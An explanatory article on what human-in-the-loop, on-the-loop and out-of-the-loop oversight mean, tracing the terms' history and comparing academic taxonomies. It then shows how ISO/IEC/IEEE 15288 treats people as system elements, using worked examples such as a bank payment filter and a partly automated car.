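# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight: definitions, people as system elements in ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, and the limits of supervision

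## What do "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" mean?

Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop describe the part a person plays in an automated system while it runs. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must contribute something, usually approval, before the system's output can take effect. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by default, and a person can stop, change or override it. In a human-out-of-the-loop arrangement, nobody can affect the system's decisions while it runs. Engineers, soldiers, lawyers and software companies use these terms, not always with the same meanings, for aircraft, missiles, cars, fraud filters and, more recently, AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions themselves).

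### Control loops and supervisory control

The "loop" was originally a control loop, like the one in a household thermostat. The thermostat measures the room's temperature, compares it with the temperature set on the dial, switches the heater on or off, and measures again. This is a loop because the heater's effect on the room shows up in the next measurement. An autopilot that holds an aircraft at a chosen altitude works the same way, but much faster. It measures the altitude, calculates a correction, moves the control surfaces, and measures again. A toaster on a timer has no such loop, because it heats for a set time whatever happens to the bread. Engineers call this open-loop control.

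A person can take over any of these steps. A pilot flying by hand reads the altimeter, moves the stick and reads the altimeter again, and without the pilot the loop does not close. Once the autopilot is on, the pilot chooses an altitude and watches the machine hold it, which is called supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, gives the term a strict and a broad definition. In the strict sense, people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through its own sensors and effectors (the parts that act on the world). The broad sense also includes a computer that condenses data into a display, or expands a short command into many detailed movements, without any immediate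 feedback. The person at the console may be unable to tell which kind of machine it is, since everything passes through the computer either way.

The name comes from an analogy with the workplace. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarise the results for the manager. The simplest case in the report is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open", which reverses the automatic closing. A more demanding case is an operator on a ship who tells a robot arm on the seabed to take a nut off a bolt, and leaves the computer to grip, turn, pull and test whether the nut has come free.

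Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* adds a sixth step, diagnosing problems. These steps feed back into one another at different speeds. Small adjustments happen within monitoring, at very short intervals. An intervention leads to new instructions after a longer delay, and what the supervisor learns changes the plan after an even longer one. So even one person supervising one machine takes part in several nested loops.

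*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) starts from the observation that even an electric power network, which largely runs itself, still needs people to supervise, adjust, maintain and extend it.

### Where the words came from

In *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) traced the terms by hand through the Internet Archive and Google Scholar. The first printed use of "human in the loop" they found is in a note on target tracking in a 1958 US Naval Research Laboratory progress report, though engineers were probably using the phrase in conversation in the 1940s.

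In 1954, H. P. Birmingham and F. V. Taylor wrote about man-machine control systems and treated the operator as a component. Like other engineers of that period, they did not use "in the loop" to mean a safeguard, and they regarded watching the machine for safety as a separate job. They considered people awkward components because people adapt. An operator will compensate for a bad control system, which helps the designer, but an equation for a person's behaviour in one control loop fails in the next. They therefore recommended keeping the operator's task as mathematically simple as possible, ideally no more complex than the work of "a simple amplifier", and using a mechanical part instead wherever one would do.

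"Man out of the loop" was in print by 1963, when Joseph Shea, a manager of the Apollo programme, mentioned it as one of many catchphrases already in use. "On the loop" is much newer. Anderson and Fort's earliest example, from 2000, concerns a virtual museum whose visitors feel the exhibits' surfaces through touch-feedback devices. The "on" seems to have come from "hands-on".

The vocabulary spread from control engineering along three lines. One stayed close to its origin, in aviation, process control and simulation. AcqNotes' *Human in the Loop*, a reference page on US defence acquisition, defines the simulation sense as a model that needs a person to interact with it as it runs, such as a flight simulator. Anderson and Fort date this use to 1988. The person in such a loop is often a trainee with no protective role.

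The weapons debate gave the three terms the tidy form in which most people now meet them. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, divides robotic weapons as follows:

- A human-in-the-loop weapon picks targets and attacks them "only with a human command".
- A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both by itself, while an operator watches over it and is able to override it.
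- A human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do both "without any human input or interaction".

Human Rights Watch uses the term "fully autonomous weapon" for out-of-the-loop weapons and for on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is so limited that they are effectively out of the loop. Its report cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons but wrote that oversight would be ineffective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". Its follow-up, *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), matches the on-the-loop weapon to what US policy calls a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system".

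In 2020, the military writer T. X. Hammes objected to definitions of this kind, arguing that no weapon operates without human input because people design, build, position and program it. That is true, and a fair complaint about the phrase "without any human input", but the distinction still holds because it concerns whether anyone can affect a strike once the weapon is searching for a target.

The US Air Force wanted to move people "on the loop". Its 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, quoted in Computerwoche's *U.S. Air Force foretells drone that can make attack decisions*, predicted that people would increasingly move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would monitor "the execution of certain decisions". The plan predates the earliest monitoring use of "on the loop" in Anderson and Fort's survey, which is from 2011, so the survey's dates are best read as the latest possible starting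 points. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, Colonel Brandon Baker, the service's director of remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, explained that the change would allow one pilot to take charge of a fleet of small aircraft instead of controlling a single one. He added that a person would still make the decisions about air strikes.

In machine learning, "human in the loop" has since about 1993 meant that people help to train an algorithm, usually by labeling data. For instance, they mark thousands of past payments as honest or fraudulent, and the training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match their labels. Some versions pick out the examples that will improve the model most and send only those to people. The loop runs from the model to its errors, to new labels and back to a better model. But one turn of it can take weeks, and the people who label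 the data may never see a decision that the finished system makes.

Anderson and Fort see two opposed ideas in this history. One treats the person as a component that engineers simplify and eventually remove, and the other as an overseer who stands outside the system and controls it. They think this contradiction makes the terms unfit for ethics, and propose instead a scale for how fully a person takes part in the community that creates a technology. A safety rider in a self-driving car who can do little more than press a red stop button scores lowest on inclusion and guidance. The scale is useful for describing the rider's job, but not for determining whether pressing the button will stop the car. The loop terms are still useful for that question, despite their confused history.

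### One payment filter, three roles

Suppose a bank runs software to block suspicious payments. For each payment, the software computes a score for the likelihood of fraud from the amount, the payee, the device and the customer's past habits, then compares the score with a threshold.

With a human in the loop, the software sends a high-scoring payment to a fraud analyst with a recommendation to block it, and the block takes effect only when the analyst confirms it. This step is called an approval gate, because the system waits for a person's approval before acting. The analyst can refuse, or telephone the customer first. The bank must also decide what happens to payments waiting for review. If it lets them through, a thief may have the money before anyone looks. If it holds them, the software has in practice already stopped each payment on its own, and the analyst decides only whether to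 make the stop permanent.

With a human on the loop, the software blocks payments by itself, even when the analyst is away. The analyst watches a list of blocks as they happen and releases any that look wrong. The bank could also build in a veto window, a limited time in which a person can stop an action before it happens. For example, the software could announce a block, wait ten minutes and then carry it out unless the analyst stops it.

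With the human out of the loop, the software blocks payments and nobody at the bank can prevent or release a block while the software is running. Staff may read a monthly report, compensate customers who complain and set a different threshold for the next version, but these steps come too late for the payments already blocked.

An analyst in the loop and an analyst on the loop may have identical screens with the same two buttons. If the analyst in the loop presses neither button, the payment waits, whereas if the analyst on the loop presses neither, the system carries out its own decision about the payment.

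### Levels and stages of automation

Many real systems fall between these three roles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed a finer scale of ten levels. The table below paraphrases a later wording, now the best known, and applies it to the payment filter.

| Level | What the computer does | In the payment filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The analyst reads raw payments and blocks by hand |
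| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | The screen shows "pass", "hold", "block" and "call customer" |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows only "block" and "call customer" |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends a block, and the analyst carries it out |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The software blocks once the analyst clicks "yes" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The software blocks after ten minutes unless the analyst stops it |
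| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Every block appears on the analyst's list |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The analyst can look a block up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | The software reports only the blocks that it selects for reporting |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person | Blocks happen with no report and no way to intervene |

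The line between "in" and "on" the loop falls between level 5, an approval gate, and level 6, a veto window. Above level 6, the levels no longer match the three roles. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person is told, and the scale doesn't specify whether the person can intervene. For example, a level 7 filter with a "release" button has a human on the loop. Without the button, the filter is still at level 7, but the analyst can only watch.

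According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted their scale to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Critics later complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but Sheridan and Verplank had never meant it to.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is meant to help designers decide which functions to automate, and how far. It splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. In the payment filter, the software might collect the data and compute the score without human involvement, leave the decision to an analyst, and then freeze the money automatically after the analyst clicks. The analyst is then in the loop at the decision stage but not at the analysis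 stage.

This affects how much the analyst's approval is worth. Someone who sees only a score and a red label is judging a summary with little to check it against. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as taking work away from them. The analyst used to look for fraud in payments and now judges whether the software has found it, which is a different skill.

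### Which loop?

Whether a weapon has a human in the loop depends on which loop is meant. With the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991, the pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of airspace, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and calculates its own path to it. *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a discussion card made with the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory for military AI projects, asks whether this weapon has a human in the loop. It does if the loop is the decision to launch, but not if the loop is the guidance to the target. The card also lists people "over", "beside" and "after" the loop. These additional terms help little unless the loop is specified, and the card warns that many who use this language never specify which loop they mean.

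Large systems routinely mix these roles. Baker's pilot would be on the loop for flying a fleet and in the loop for each air strike. In the nuclear power plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, automatic safeguards insert the control rods and inject coolant in an extreme emergency, while the operators handle the follow-up and manage lesser faults. It is therefore not useful to ask whether the plant as a whole has a human in the loop.

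The payment filter has at least three loops. The shortest runs once for every payment and may take a fraction of a second. A longer one runs over a day or a week, as staff watch how many payments are blocked and adjust the threshold during a wave of fraud. The longest is the design cycle, in which engineers collect new labels, retrain the model and ask a committee to approve its release. A bank could keep people out of the first loop, on the second and in the third. It could then advertise a "human in the loop" because people take part in the design cycle, even though no employee looks at a payment before the software blocks it.

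Some official definitions contain this ambiguity. In its 2019 ethics guidelines, the European Commission's expert group on AI defined "in the loop" as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle of a system, and "on the loop" as monitoring its operation and intervening in its design cycle. An analyst who can release any blocked payment, but does not have to approve any, is in the loop under this definition but on the loop by analogy with the Human Rights Watch definitions.

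Research on driving uses these terms differently. Anderson and Fort cite a 2018 definition by Natasha Merat and colleagues under which a driver is out of the loop when not monitoring the driving situation, even if that driver is in physical control of the car. This definition describes attention, whereas the weapons definitions describe authority. A driver staring at a phone with both hands on the wheel can still steer but is out of the loop, and can be back in it a second later without any change to the car. A claim that a human is in the loop therefore needs to specify which decision the person is involved in, when, and with what power, as in "an analyst must approve each block before it takes effect".

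## How can the roles be told apart precisely?

One way to tell which role a person has is to imagine the system without them. If the system then produces nothing, the person was in the loop, but if it carries on as before, they were on the loop at most. Baum and Laux (2026) build a taxonomy around this test in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They propose their own definitions instead of surveying how others use the terms. The definitions cover only systems in operation, so they exclude people who label training data.

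### Gates and switches

Each definition relates a person to a particular decision process:

- A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce any decision without that person's contribution.
- A person is on the loop if the process produces a decision whenever nobody intervenes, but the person is able to prevent, change or override that decision, or to change the process itself.
- A person is an overseer if he or she has systematic preparation for monitoring the process and intervening in it, and is in a position to do both, so as to reduce the AI's risks substantially.

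Baum and Laux call the contribution of a person in the loop constitutive, because it is part of what makes the decision. The contribution of a person on the loop is corrective. They compare the person in the loop to a gate that stops the process until someone opens it. The person on the loop is more like a railway switch, which lets the process continue by default but allows someone to divert it.

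This test separates level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, an approval gate, from level 6, a veto window. Suppose the software flags a thousand payments while the bank's fraud analyst is ill for a week. At level 5 it blocks none of them, and at level 6 it blocks them all. The labels describe a person's place in a chain of causes, not how much influence the person has, so the length of the veto window does not change the label. An analyst with ten days to veto a block is on the loop, and one whose manager expects an approval within three seconds is in the loop, even though the first may have far more influence.

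A single case can also mislead. When an analyst on the loop releases a payment, the release would not have happened without the analyst, just as if the analyst were in the loop. Baum and Laux therefore distinguish being necessary for one outcome from being necessary for the process. An auditor who examines only the released payments will find a human decision behind every one, so the auditor must look at the payments that nobody touched to learn which role the analyst has.

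### Corrections during, after and before a decision

A person on the loop can correct a system at different times. In synchronous oversight, the person watches in real time and can stop the current decision. In asynchronous oversight, the person reads logs or audits every day or week and changes the system's later behavior, for instance by raising a threshold, but the logged decisions have already taken effect. In anticipatory oversight, the person sets limits before the system acts, for example by ruling that the software may never block a payment to a hospital. Baum and Laux regard this as a different kind of control because the person judges the range of decisions open to the system rather than individual decisions.

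Anticipatory oversight sounds much like ordinary design, because engineers also restrict a system in advance. Baum and Laux set three conditions to distinguish them: the system must already be in service, the limits must concern the particular setting where it operates, and the person must be able to revise them after seeing how it behaves. A choice that nobody can revisit therefore counts as design. The bank's rule about hospitals would qualify as oversight if staff reviewed it every month.

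Whether a system is "in service" depends on the point of view. Baum and Laux borrow two roles from the EU AI Act. The provider develops or markets a system, and the deployer uses it under its own authority. A bank that deploys a vendor's filter repeatedly configures it, runs it and inspects the results. For the vendor, all of these rounds are part of the filter's runtime, which lasts from its first deployment to its retirement. A bank that changes the threshold between two runs is therefore still intervening in a live system from the vendor's point of view.

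Their worked example is a partly automated car:

| What the car does | If the driver does nothing | The driver's role |
|---|---|---|
| Changes lane after the driver confirms | The car stays in its lane | In the loop |
| Picks a route that avoids traffic, which the driver can override | The car takes the new route | On the loop, synchronous |
| Brakes in an emergency, at a sensitivity the driver can adjust beforehand | The car brakes | On the loop, anticipatory |
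| Brakes in an emergency, at a fixed sensitivity | The car brakes | Out of the loop |

The last row is not in their example, but it follows from their definitions. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct it as it occurs, but a driver who has adjusted the trigger distance, perhaps within limits set by law, has influenced every emergency stop the car will make. One driver can therefore have several roles on the same journey.

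These definitions make "on the loop" a very wide category. Bank staff who read a monthly report and then move the threshold are out of the loop under the weapons definitions, but Baum and Laux count them as on the loop because they can change the process. The difference matters a lot to a customer whose rent payment did not go through, and that customer learns little from "on the loop" unless the term is qualified as "synchronous" or "asynchronous".

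Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course through three months of asynchronous oversight. An AI learning assistant chatted with 159 students, and the tutors had to read and comment on at least five anonymised conversations a week. The comments had no effect on the assistant until the ninth week because the lecturer wanted to establish their quality before exposing students to any changes based on them. The researchers then turned the recurring complaints into a single revision of the assistant's standing instructions, so that it would keep its explanations of context short and give less away in its hints.

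Faas and colleagues classify the eight tutors as on the loop, but for the first eight weeks nothing a tutor wrote could change the assistant. On Baum and Laux's definition, a person who cannot change anything is not on the loop. Reading logs counts as oversight only when someone acts on what the readers find. At a workshop after six weeks, seven of the tutors were unsure what their comments achieved, and one said they "don't know whether it helps". The one revision did not resolve their doubts, since all eight raised the same concern at the second workshop.

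### Judging alongside the machine or through it

Baum and Laux treat a person's ability to judge the machine independently as a second dimension, separate from the person's place in the chain of causes. In "complementary intelligence", the person and the machine work separately and the person forms their own view. In "hybrid intelligence", the person reasons by means of what the machine supplies. The test is whether the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgement by other means. A radiologist who examines a mammogram on which software has marked suspicious areas could have read the same image without the marks. A surgeon whose headset projects the structures beneath the tissue is responding to something nobody could see without it.

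People in the loop and people on it may or may not judge independently of the system. A judge who weighs a reoffending score against the rest of a case is in the loop and judges independently, but the surgeon, who is also in the loop, does not. An operator who watches warehouse robots through a dashboard and camera feeds is on the loop and judges independently. The most worrying case is a doctor on the loop in intensive care, where software raises alerts by itself and the doctor can reorder or override them. After long use, the doctor has learned from the software what a dangerous decline looks like. Even when overruling an alert, the doctor may be relying on what they learned from the software, and may miss the same patients it misses.

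Baum and Laux admit that dependence comes in degrees and that nobody yet knows how to measure it. The words "in principle" also make their test lenient. The radiologist could have read the scan unaided, but if the marks were on the screen from the start, nobody knows what an unaided reading would have found. The warehouse operator's independence depends largely on the cameras. With just a dashboard fed by the robots' own data, the operator would miss any fault that the data didn't record.

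### Is an approver an overseer?

Baum and Laux's most contentious claim is that human oversight always takes place on the loop. They reason that oversight means supervising a process from outside, whereas someone whose approval the process needs is part of it. A person who approves decisions is therefore not overseeing them in that capacity. Their example is someone who must click "approve" for every decision and does so without any real judgement, which puts them in the loop but isn't oversight. A well-prepared person on the loop, who leaves most decisions alone and stops the bad ones, may protect people better. Baum and Laux therefore think the AI Act's demand for effective oversight could offer stronger protection than the limit on "solely" automated decisions in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

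The careless approver shows that being in the loop is not enough for oversight, but not that approval and oversight exclude each other. An analyst might read every file and refuse one block in ten because the customer has a good explanation. This analyst monitors the software, intervenes and reduces harm, and so seems to meet every condition in the definition of an overseer. Someone who has a veto but never looks at the screen oversees nothing, so being on the loop does not guarantee oversight either, as Baum and Laux accept.

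They can reply that the careful analyst has two roles, approving blocks and overseeing the software. But by their own definition, a person is on the loop only if the process produces a decision by default, and this software never blocks a payment by default. The analyst must therefore be on the loop of another process, such as payment scoring, which runs unaided. So the claim can be defended only by choosing the process carefully, which makes it closer to a rule for using the word "oversight" than a finding about people who approve things.

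Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, prefer gates to monitoring because people watch a system less closely as it becomes more reliable. They want procedures to include steps that designers never hand over to software, however capable it becomes, because the standard for doing those steps well is itself a human judgement. They apply the idea to qualitative content analysis, a research method in which people sort passages of text into categories. Researchers must assemble the vocabulary of the field, decide which proposed categories to keep, and discuss the finished set with colleagues or people from the field. The AI agent that sorts the text cannot start until that discussion has been recorded.

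A person has to write or argue something to open these gates, not just click. But the software can check only that a record exists, so a researcher in a hurry could sign off categories that nobody had discussed. Lehle and Kaesmayr offer the design as a complement to monitoring and have not tested its effects on people's work.

### One person, two roles

One person is often both part of a process and its overseer. In Baum and Laux's example, the driver may have to choose the destination, which is an in-the-loop role, while also supervising the automated driving, which is an on-the-loop role. The two roles can conflict. Someone who runs a process knows it well but may have an interest in its going smoothly. That person is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. Baum and Laux argue that the roles remain distinct even when one person holds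 both, and that designers should treat the overlap as a problem to reduce.

One remedy is to add overseers further from the work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, including Baum and Laux, 2026) describes three layers of oversight, using a hospital as the example. In the real-time layer, a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool also corrects its mistakes for individual patients. In the systemic layer, a system designer looks for a gradual decline in the model's accuracy over many cases. In the compliance layer, an officer can order retraining based on patient reports. Baum and Laux's other remedy is to have the software flag where the operator's judgements differ from an independent benchmark.

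Adding overseers can create a risk that each will leave the responsibility to another. Gaube and colleagues noticed this risk when they used their framework to document a hiring system with two designated overseers.

Another objection is that the label depends on which process is meant, as with the AMRAAM missile. The fraud analyst is a gate for blocking payments, but at most on the loop for scoring them. Baum and Laux accept this and attach each label to a named process, as they do for the car. This keeps the labels consistent but gives a regulator no basis for choosing the process, and a company will prefer the one that makes its staff look most involved. A sensible choice is the process that ends when somebody gains or loses something, in this case when the customer can no longer use the money.

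### People as oracles

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, sort the same arrangements by how much a person's answers can change the result. They use tools from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve.

A reduction is a way of solving one problem with help from someone who can solve another. Suppose Ana wants to know whether a number is odd, and her helper can only say whether a number is even. She adds one to her number and asks whether the result is even. The helper's reply, unchanged, is her answer. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction. Finding a secret number between 1 and 100 takes more questions. If the helper can only say whether the secret number is larger than a given one, Ana can ask about 50, then about 25 or 75 depending on the reply, and will need at most seven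 questions. This is a Turing reduction, which allows any number of questions and lets each depend on earlier replies. The helper is called an oracle because the theory doesn't specify how it finds its answers.

In Chiodo and colleagues' scheme, the software is the procedure and the person is the oracle. They do not assume that the person is right, or even consistent, only that the designer could not have programmed the answers. A question to the person counts as a "real query" if different answers would leave different sets of final outputs possible. The person can also stop the software, but stopping it without an output does not count as a different output. This gives three classes, which they illustrate with a route planner:

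- Trivial monitoring has no real queries. The software shows the driver one route, to take or leave.
- Endpoint action has exactly one real query, and the reply is the final output, as in a many-one reduction. The software shows several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and the driver picks one.
- Involved interaction has more than one real query, possibly with no fixed limit, as in a Turing reduction. The driver types "I want to visit my sibling", and the software asks when, what the driver needs to bring and who else is coming. It may end by suggesting the train, or a day closer to the sibling's birthday.

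The two papers disagree about the simplest case, in which nothing happens until the driver accepts the single route. Baum and Laux would call the driver a gate, and so in the loop, because the output needs the person. Chiodo and colleagues look at how many different outputs the person could bring about, so they call the same arrangement trivial monitoring and match it to a human on the loop who can only stop the process. An analyst who can only approve or refuse a block is therefore essential by Baum and Laux's test. Chiodo and colleagues would class the analyst's role as trivial, though they agree that the power to stop a machine can be crucial for safety.

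The mathematics does not account for human limits. Answering twenty yes-or-no questions about a journey is roughly equivalent, computationally, to choosing one route from a list of more than a million, but only the questions are useful to a driver.

It also leaves out human habits, which is a problem when Chiodo and colleagues discuss SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice treated the score itself as an automated decision because lenders relied on it so heavily. Chiodo and colleagues say the lenders had slipped from endpoint action into trivial monitoring. But their definition of a real query depends on what a different answer could do, and a lender who always follows the score could still have decided otherwise. The slip was in the lenders' behaviour, which the three classes do not measure.

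### Ways to fail

For behaviour, Chiodo and colleagues have a separate list of failures in five categories. One of their cases is the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, which an automatic system detected but people had to confirm before calling the fire brigade.

| Where the failure lies | Examples from the list | At Notre-Dame |
|---|---|---|
| Machine components | Unexpected inputs, biased or wrong outputs | None noted, since the system detected the fire |
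| Process and workflow | Too little time, power or support; unrealistic expectations; late warnings | An employee on the third day of the job worked unsupervised, and checking the attic meant a six-minute climb |
| Human–machine interface | Incomplete outputs, confusing displays, too little training | The message said "fire" without an exact location, and the guard climbed to the wrong attic |
| The person | Fatigue, stress, automation bias, lack of courage | The employee rang a manager before the fire brigade |
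| Outside circumstances | Unreasonable laws, social or workplace pressure | Fire alarms in France do not call the fire brigade automatically |

More than thirty minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade. Baum and Laux's terms help explain the delay. The people at the cathedral were a gate, so no help could come until they acted. A gate is the cautious choice when acting is dangerous, as with a weapon, but not when waiting is dangerous.

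The list began with ethics consultations that one of the paper's authors held with more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022. The developers understood technical faults well, but several dismissed other failures as "human error" and so not their responsibility. The authors then compared these observations with published research. The resulting checklist is useful, but it does not show how often each failure occurs.

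Chiodo and colleagues expect the classes to fail in different ways. Under trivial monitoring, the person has little to do and may grow tired or lack the confidence to stop the machine. In endpoint action, the person makes only one decision, and a confusing screen can ruin it. In involved interaction, roles can become unclear, and a large number of questions can be mistaken for real influence.

### Responsibility against explanation

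Despite these risks, Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where possible. Each question shows the person part of what the software is working on, and breaks one large black box into several smaller ones. For example, if a lending program prompts a bank employee to say whether an applicant's postcode is relevant, the employee can object before the program produces a score.

The same exchange makes it harder to assign legal responsibility. The person's answers change what the software does next, while the software's questions change how the person sees the case. After thirty rounds, even a complete log may not show which contribution led to a bad loan. With trivial monitoring or endpoint action, a court can identify one human decision at the end, but the person who made it may have understood very little of what came before. At Notre-Dame, this approach would hold the new employee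 alone responsible.

Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, but their argument is informal, and the claim does not follow from the mathematics of reductions. Engineers could weaken the trade-off by rerunning the software with one of the person's answers changed and comparing the results to see how that answer affected the software's next step. But the changed answer may lead to new questions, and engineers cannot tell from a log how the person would have answered them.

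## What does ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 say about the people in a system?

Under the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, engineers can count people as part of a system or as part of its surroundings, depending on where they draw the line between the two, called the system boundary. The driver of a partly automated car can be in the loop for a lane change and out of it for emergency braking, but neither label determines whether the driver is part of the system.

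### A standard for processes

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE publish the standard jointly. The current text, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), describes thirty processes that cover the life of a human-made system from conception to retirement. Two cover agreements between buyers and suppliers, six cover the organisation that does the work, eight cover project management, and fourteen cover the technical work, from analysing the need to disposing of the system. The processes apply to both one-off and mass-produced systems.

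ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 first appeared in 2002 and was revised in 2008. The edition numbering restarted in 2015, when the text became a joint ISO/IEC/IEEE standard, so the 2023 edition is labelled the second. ISO (2023) lists it as current and the 2015 edition as withdrawn. A companion standard for defence programmes, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), follows the 2023 text.

The standard does not prescribe a life cycle model, a development method or a modelling technique. A company that wants to claim conformance first declares which of the processes it uses. According to the previous edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2015), the company must then show that it either achieved all the outcomes of those processes or met all the requirements for their activities and tasks. It can also adapt the processes and claim "tailored conformance". The 2023 edition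 keeps these three options. Conformance therefore concerns how a company works and does not show that anyone can stop the product once it is running.

The standard also doesn't define the three loop roles, and its list of terms has no entry for "human" or "overseer". But the roles can be described using two terms it does define. A process is a set of activities that turn inputs into outputs, and an interface is a point where elements meet and act on each other or communicate. A person in the loop carries out an activity that the process needs for its output, a person on the loop has an interface for stopping or changing that output, and a person out of the loop has no such activity or interface.

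Engineers can also write a role down in the "operational concept", which the standard defines as a broad description of how an organisation intends to operate a particular system, from the perspective of its users and operators. For the bank's payment filter, this could state who reviews a blocked payment, how soon, and what happens to it if nobody does.

### Elements, operators and users

The 2015 wording of the standard defines a system as a combination of interacting elements organised to achieve one or more stated purposes. *System (glossary)* in SEBoK, an online reference work on systems engineering, quotes from this wording. The system-of-interest is the system whose life cycle a project is managing. The 2015 wording also defines an element as a discrete part that somebody can implement to fulfil specified requirements, according to SEBoK's *System Element (glossary)*.

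The 2023 edition lists what such parts can be: hardware, software, data, humans, processes, services, procedures, facilities, materials and naturally occurring entities. Humans were already on the list in ISO/IEC (2008). But the list only sets out what a system may contain, so a system with no human elements also fits the standard.

The most detailed entry about people is the one for "operator", which means an individual or organisation that "performs the operations of a system". Three notes follow it:

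- Note 1: the same individual or organisation can be both operator and user, at once or in turn.
- Note 2: an individual operator, combined with knowledge, skills and procedures, can count as an element of the system.
- Note 3: an operator may perform operations "on" a system or "of" a system, depending on whether the operating instructions lie within the system boundary.

An organisation can be an operator, so the operator of the payment filter could be the fraud analyst or the whole bank. A safety document that relies on "the operator" to catch mistakes may therefore not name any person who is watching. Note 2 covers only individuals, and the system element it describes includes more than the person. If the analyst goes on holiday and an untrained colleague takes over, the bank has changed a part of the system, even though the software and the job title are the same. Rewriting the analyst's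 procedure also changes that part.

"User" is a looser term. SEBoK's *User (glossary)* (2025) quotes the 2015 definition, which covers anyone who interacts with a system or benefits from it while it is in use. The analyst is a user of the filter, and so is a customer whose savings it protects, even if that customer has never heard of it. "Stakeholder" is looser still and covers any individual or organisation with a right, share, claim or interest in the system, such as a landlord whose rent is stuck in a blocked payment. Being a user or stakeholder does not imply any power over what the filter does.

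People can also belong to an enabling system, which supports the system-of-interest during its life cycle but "does not necessarily contribute directly to its function during operation". The standard's example is a production system, such as a factory. The bank's training course for analysts would also be an enabling system. So would the team that labels old payments for the next version of the model, even if the bank advertises that team as its "human in the loop".

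An enabling system has its own life cycle, and engineers can treat it as a system-of-interest. If the bank designs a better training course, the course becomes the system-of-interest, and its output is trained analysts.

Robert Halligan, an engineer who spent years on standards committees, complained in *Application Guidance on ISO/IEC 15288 (IEEE Std 15288-2008)* (2009) that the 2008 edition's section on human resources ignored a "critically important relationship". Staff are elements of the project, production and maintenance systems, he argued, so an organisation should develop them, for example by training, in step with the design of everything else.

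Halligan also thought the definition of an enabling system too wide, because a system that "supports" another may contribute directly to its function, and would then be part of it. Suppose a company runs driverless taxis and employs people in a control room who can stop any of them. Because the definition says "not necessarily", the company could class the control room as an enabling system and test the taxis without it. On Halligan's reasoning, the control room does part of the taxi's work, so it belongs inside the boundary and in the tests. His reasoning does not settle every case, though. In later comments he gives an external power supply as an example of something that supports a system without enabling it, and a power supply contributes directly to whatever it powers while staying outside the boundary.

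### One car, three boundaries

The entry for *system* (2024) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, allows a system's boundary to be real or abstract and to change over time. Engineers working on the same car can therefore draw the boundary in different places, and each choice changes what they specify and test.

A car might keep its lane and following distance on a motorway while the driver watches the road. It changes lane only after the driver confirms, and the driver can steer or brake at any moment. In Halligan's usage, engineers verify the car by checking that it meets its requirements, and validate it by checking that it meets the need behind them. They have to do both because a car can meet its requirements and still not meet the need if the requirements were wrong or incomplete.

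If the system is defined as the car alone, the specification covers the sensors, steering, brakes, controls and warnings. It might require a warning sound within half a second of the cameras losing sight of the lane markings. To verify this, engineers can cover the markings on a test track and time the sound, whether or not a driver hears or understands it. They can also have a machine press the brake pedal to check that it overrides the automation.

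The driver is then part of the car's environment, which the standard defines as the setting and circumstances of all influences on a system. The 2023 edition defines safety as the expectation that a system will not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". With this boundary, an attentive driver can be one of the defined conditions, and the engineers then test the car on the assumption that the driver is attentive.

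The 2015 edition gives operator instructions as an example of a procedure, so they can be a system element. If the system is the car plus its operating instructions, the engineers must also specify which roads the feature is for, where the driver's hands and eyes should be, and what to do at each warning. They verify that the handbook matches the car, for instance by having a test driver follow it exactly. Validation is harder, because buyers need a safe journey, and a correct handbook provides one only if they read, understand and follow it.

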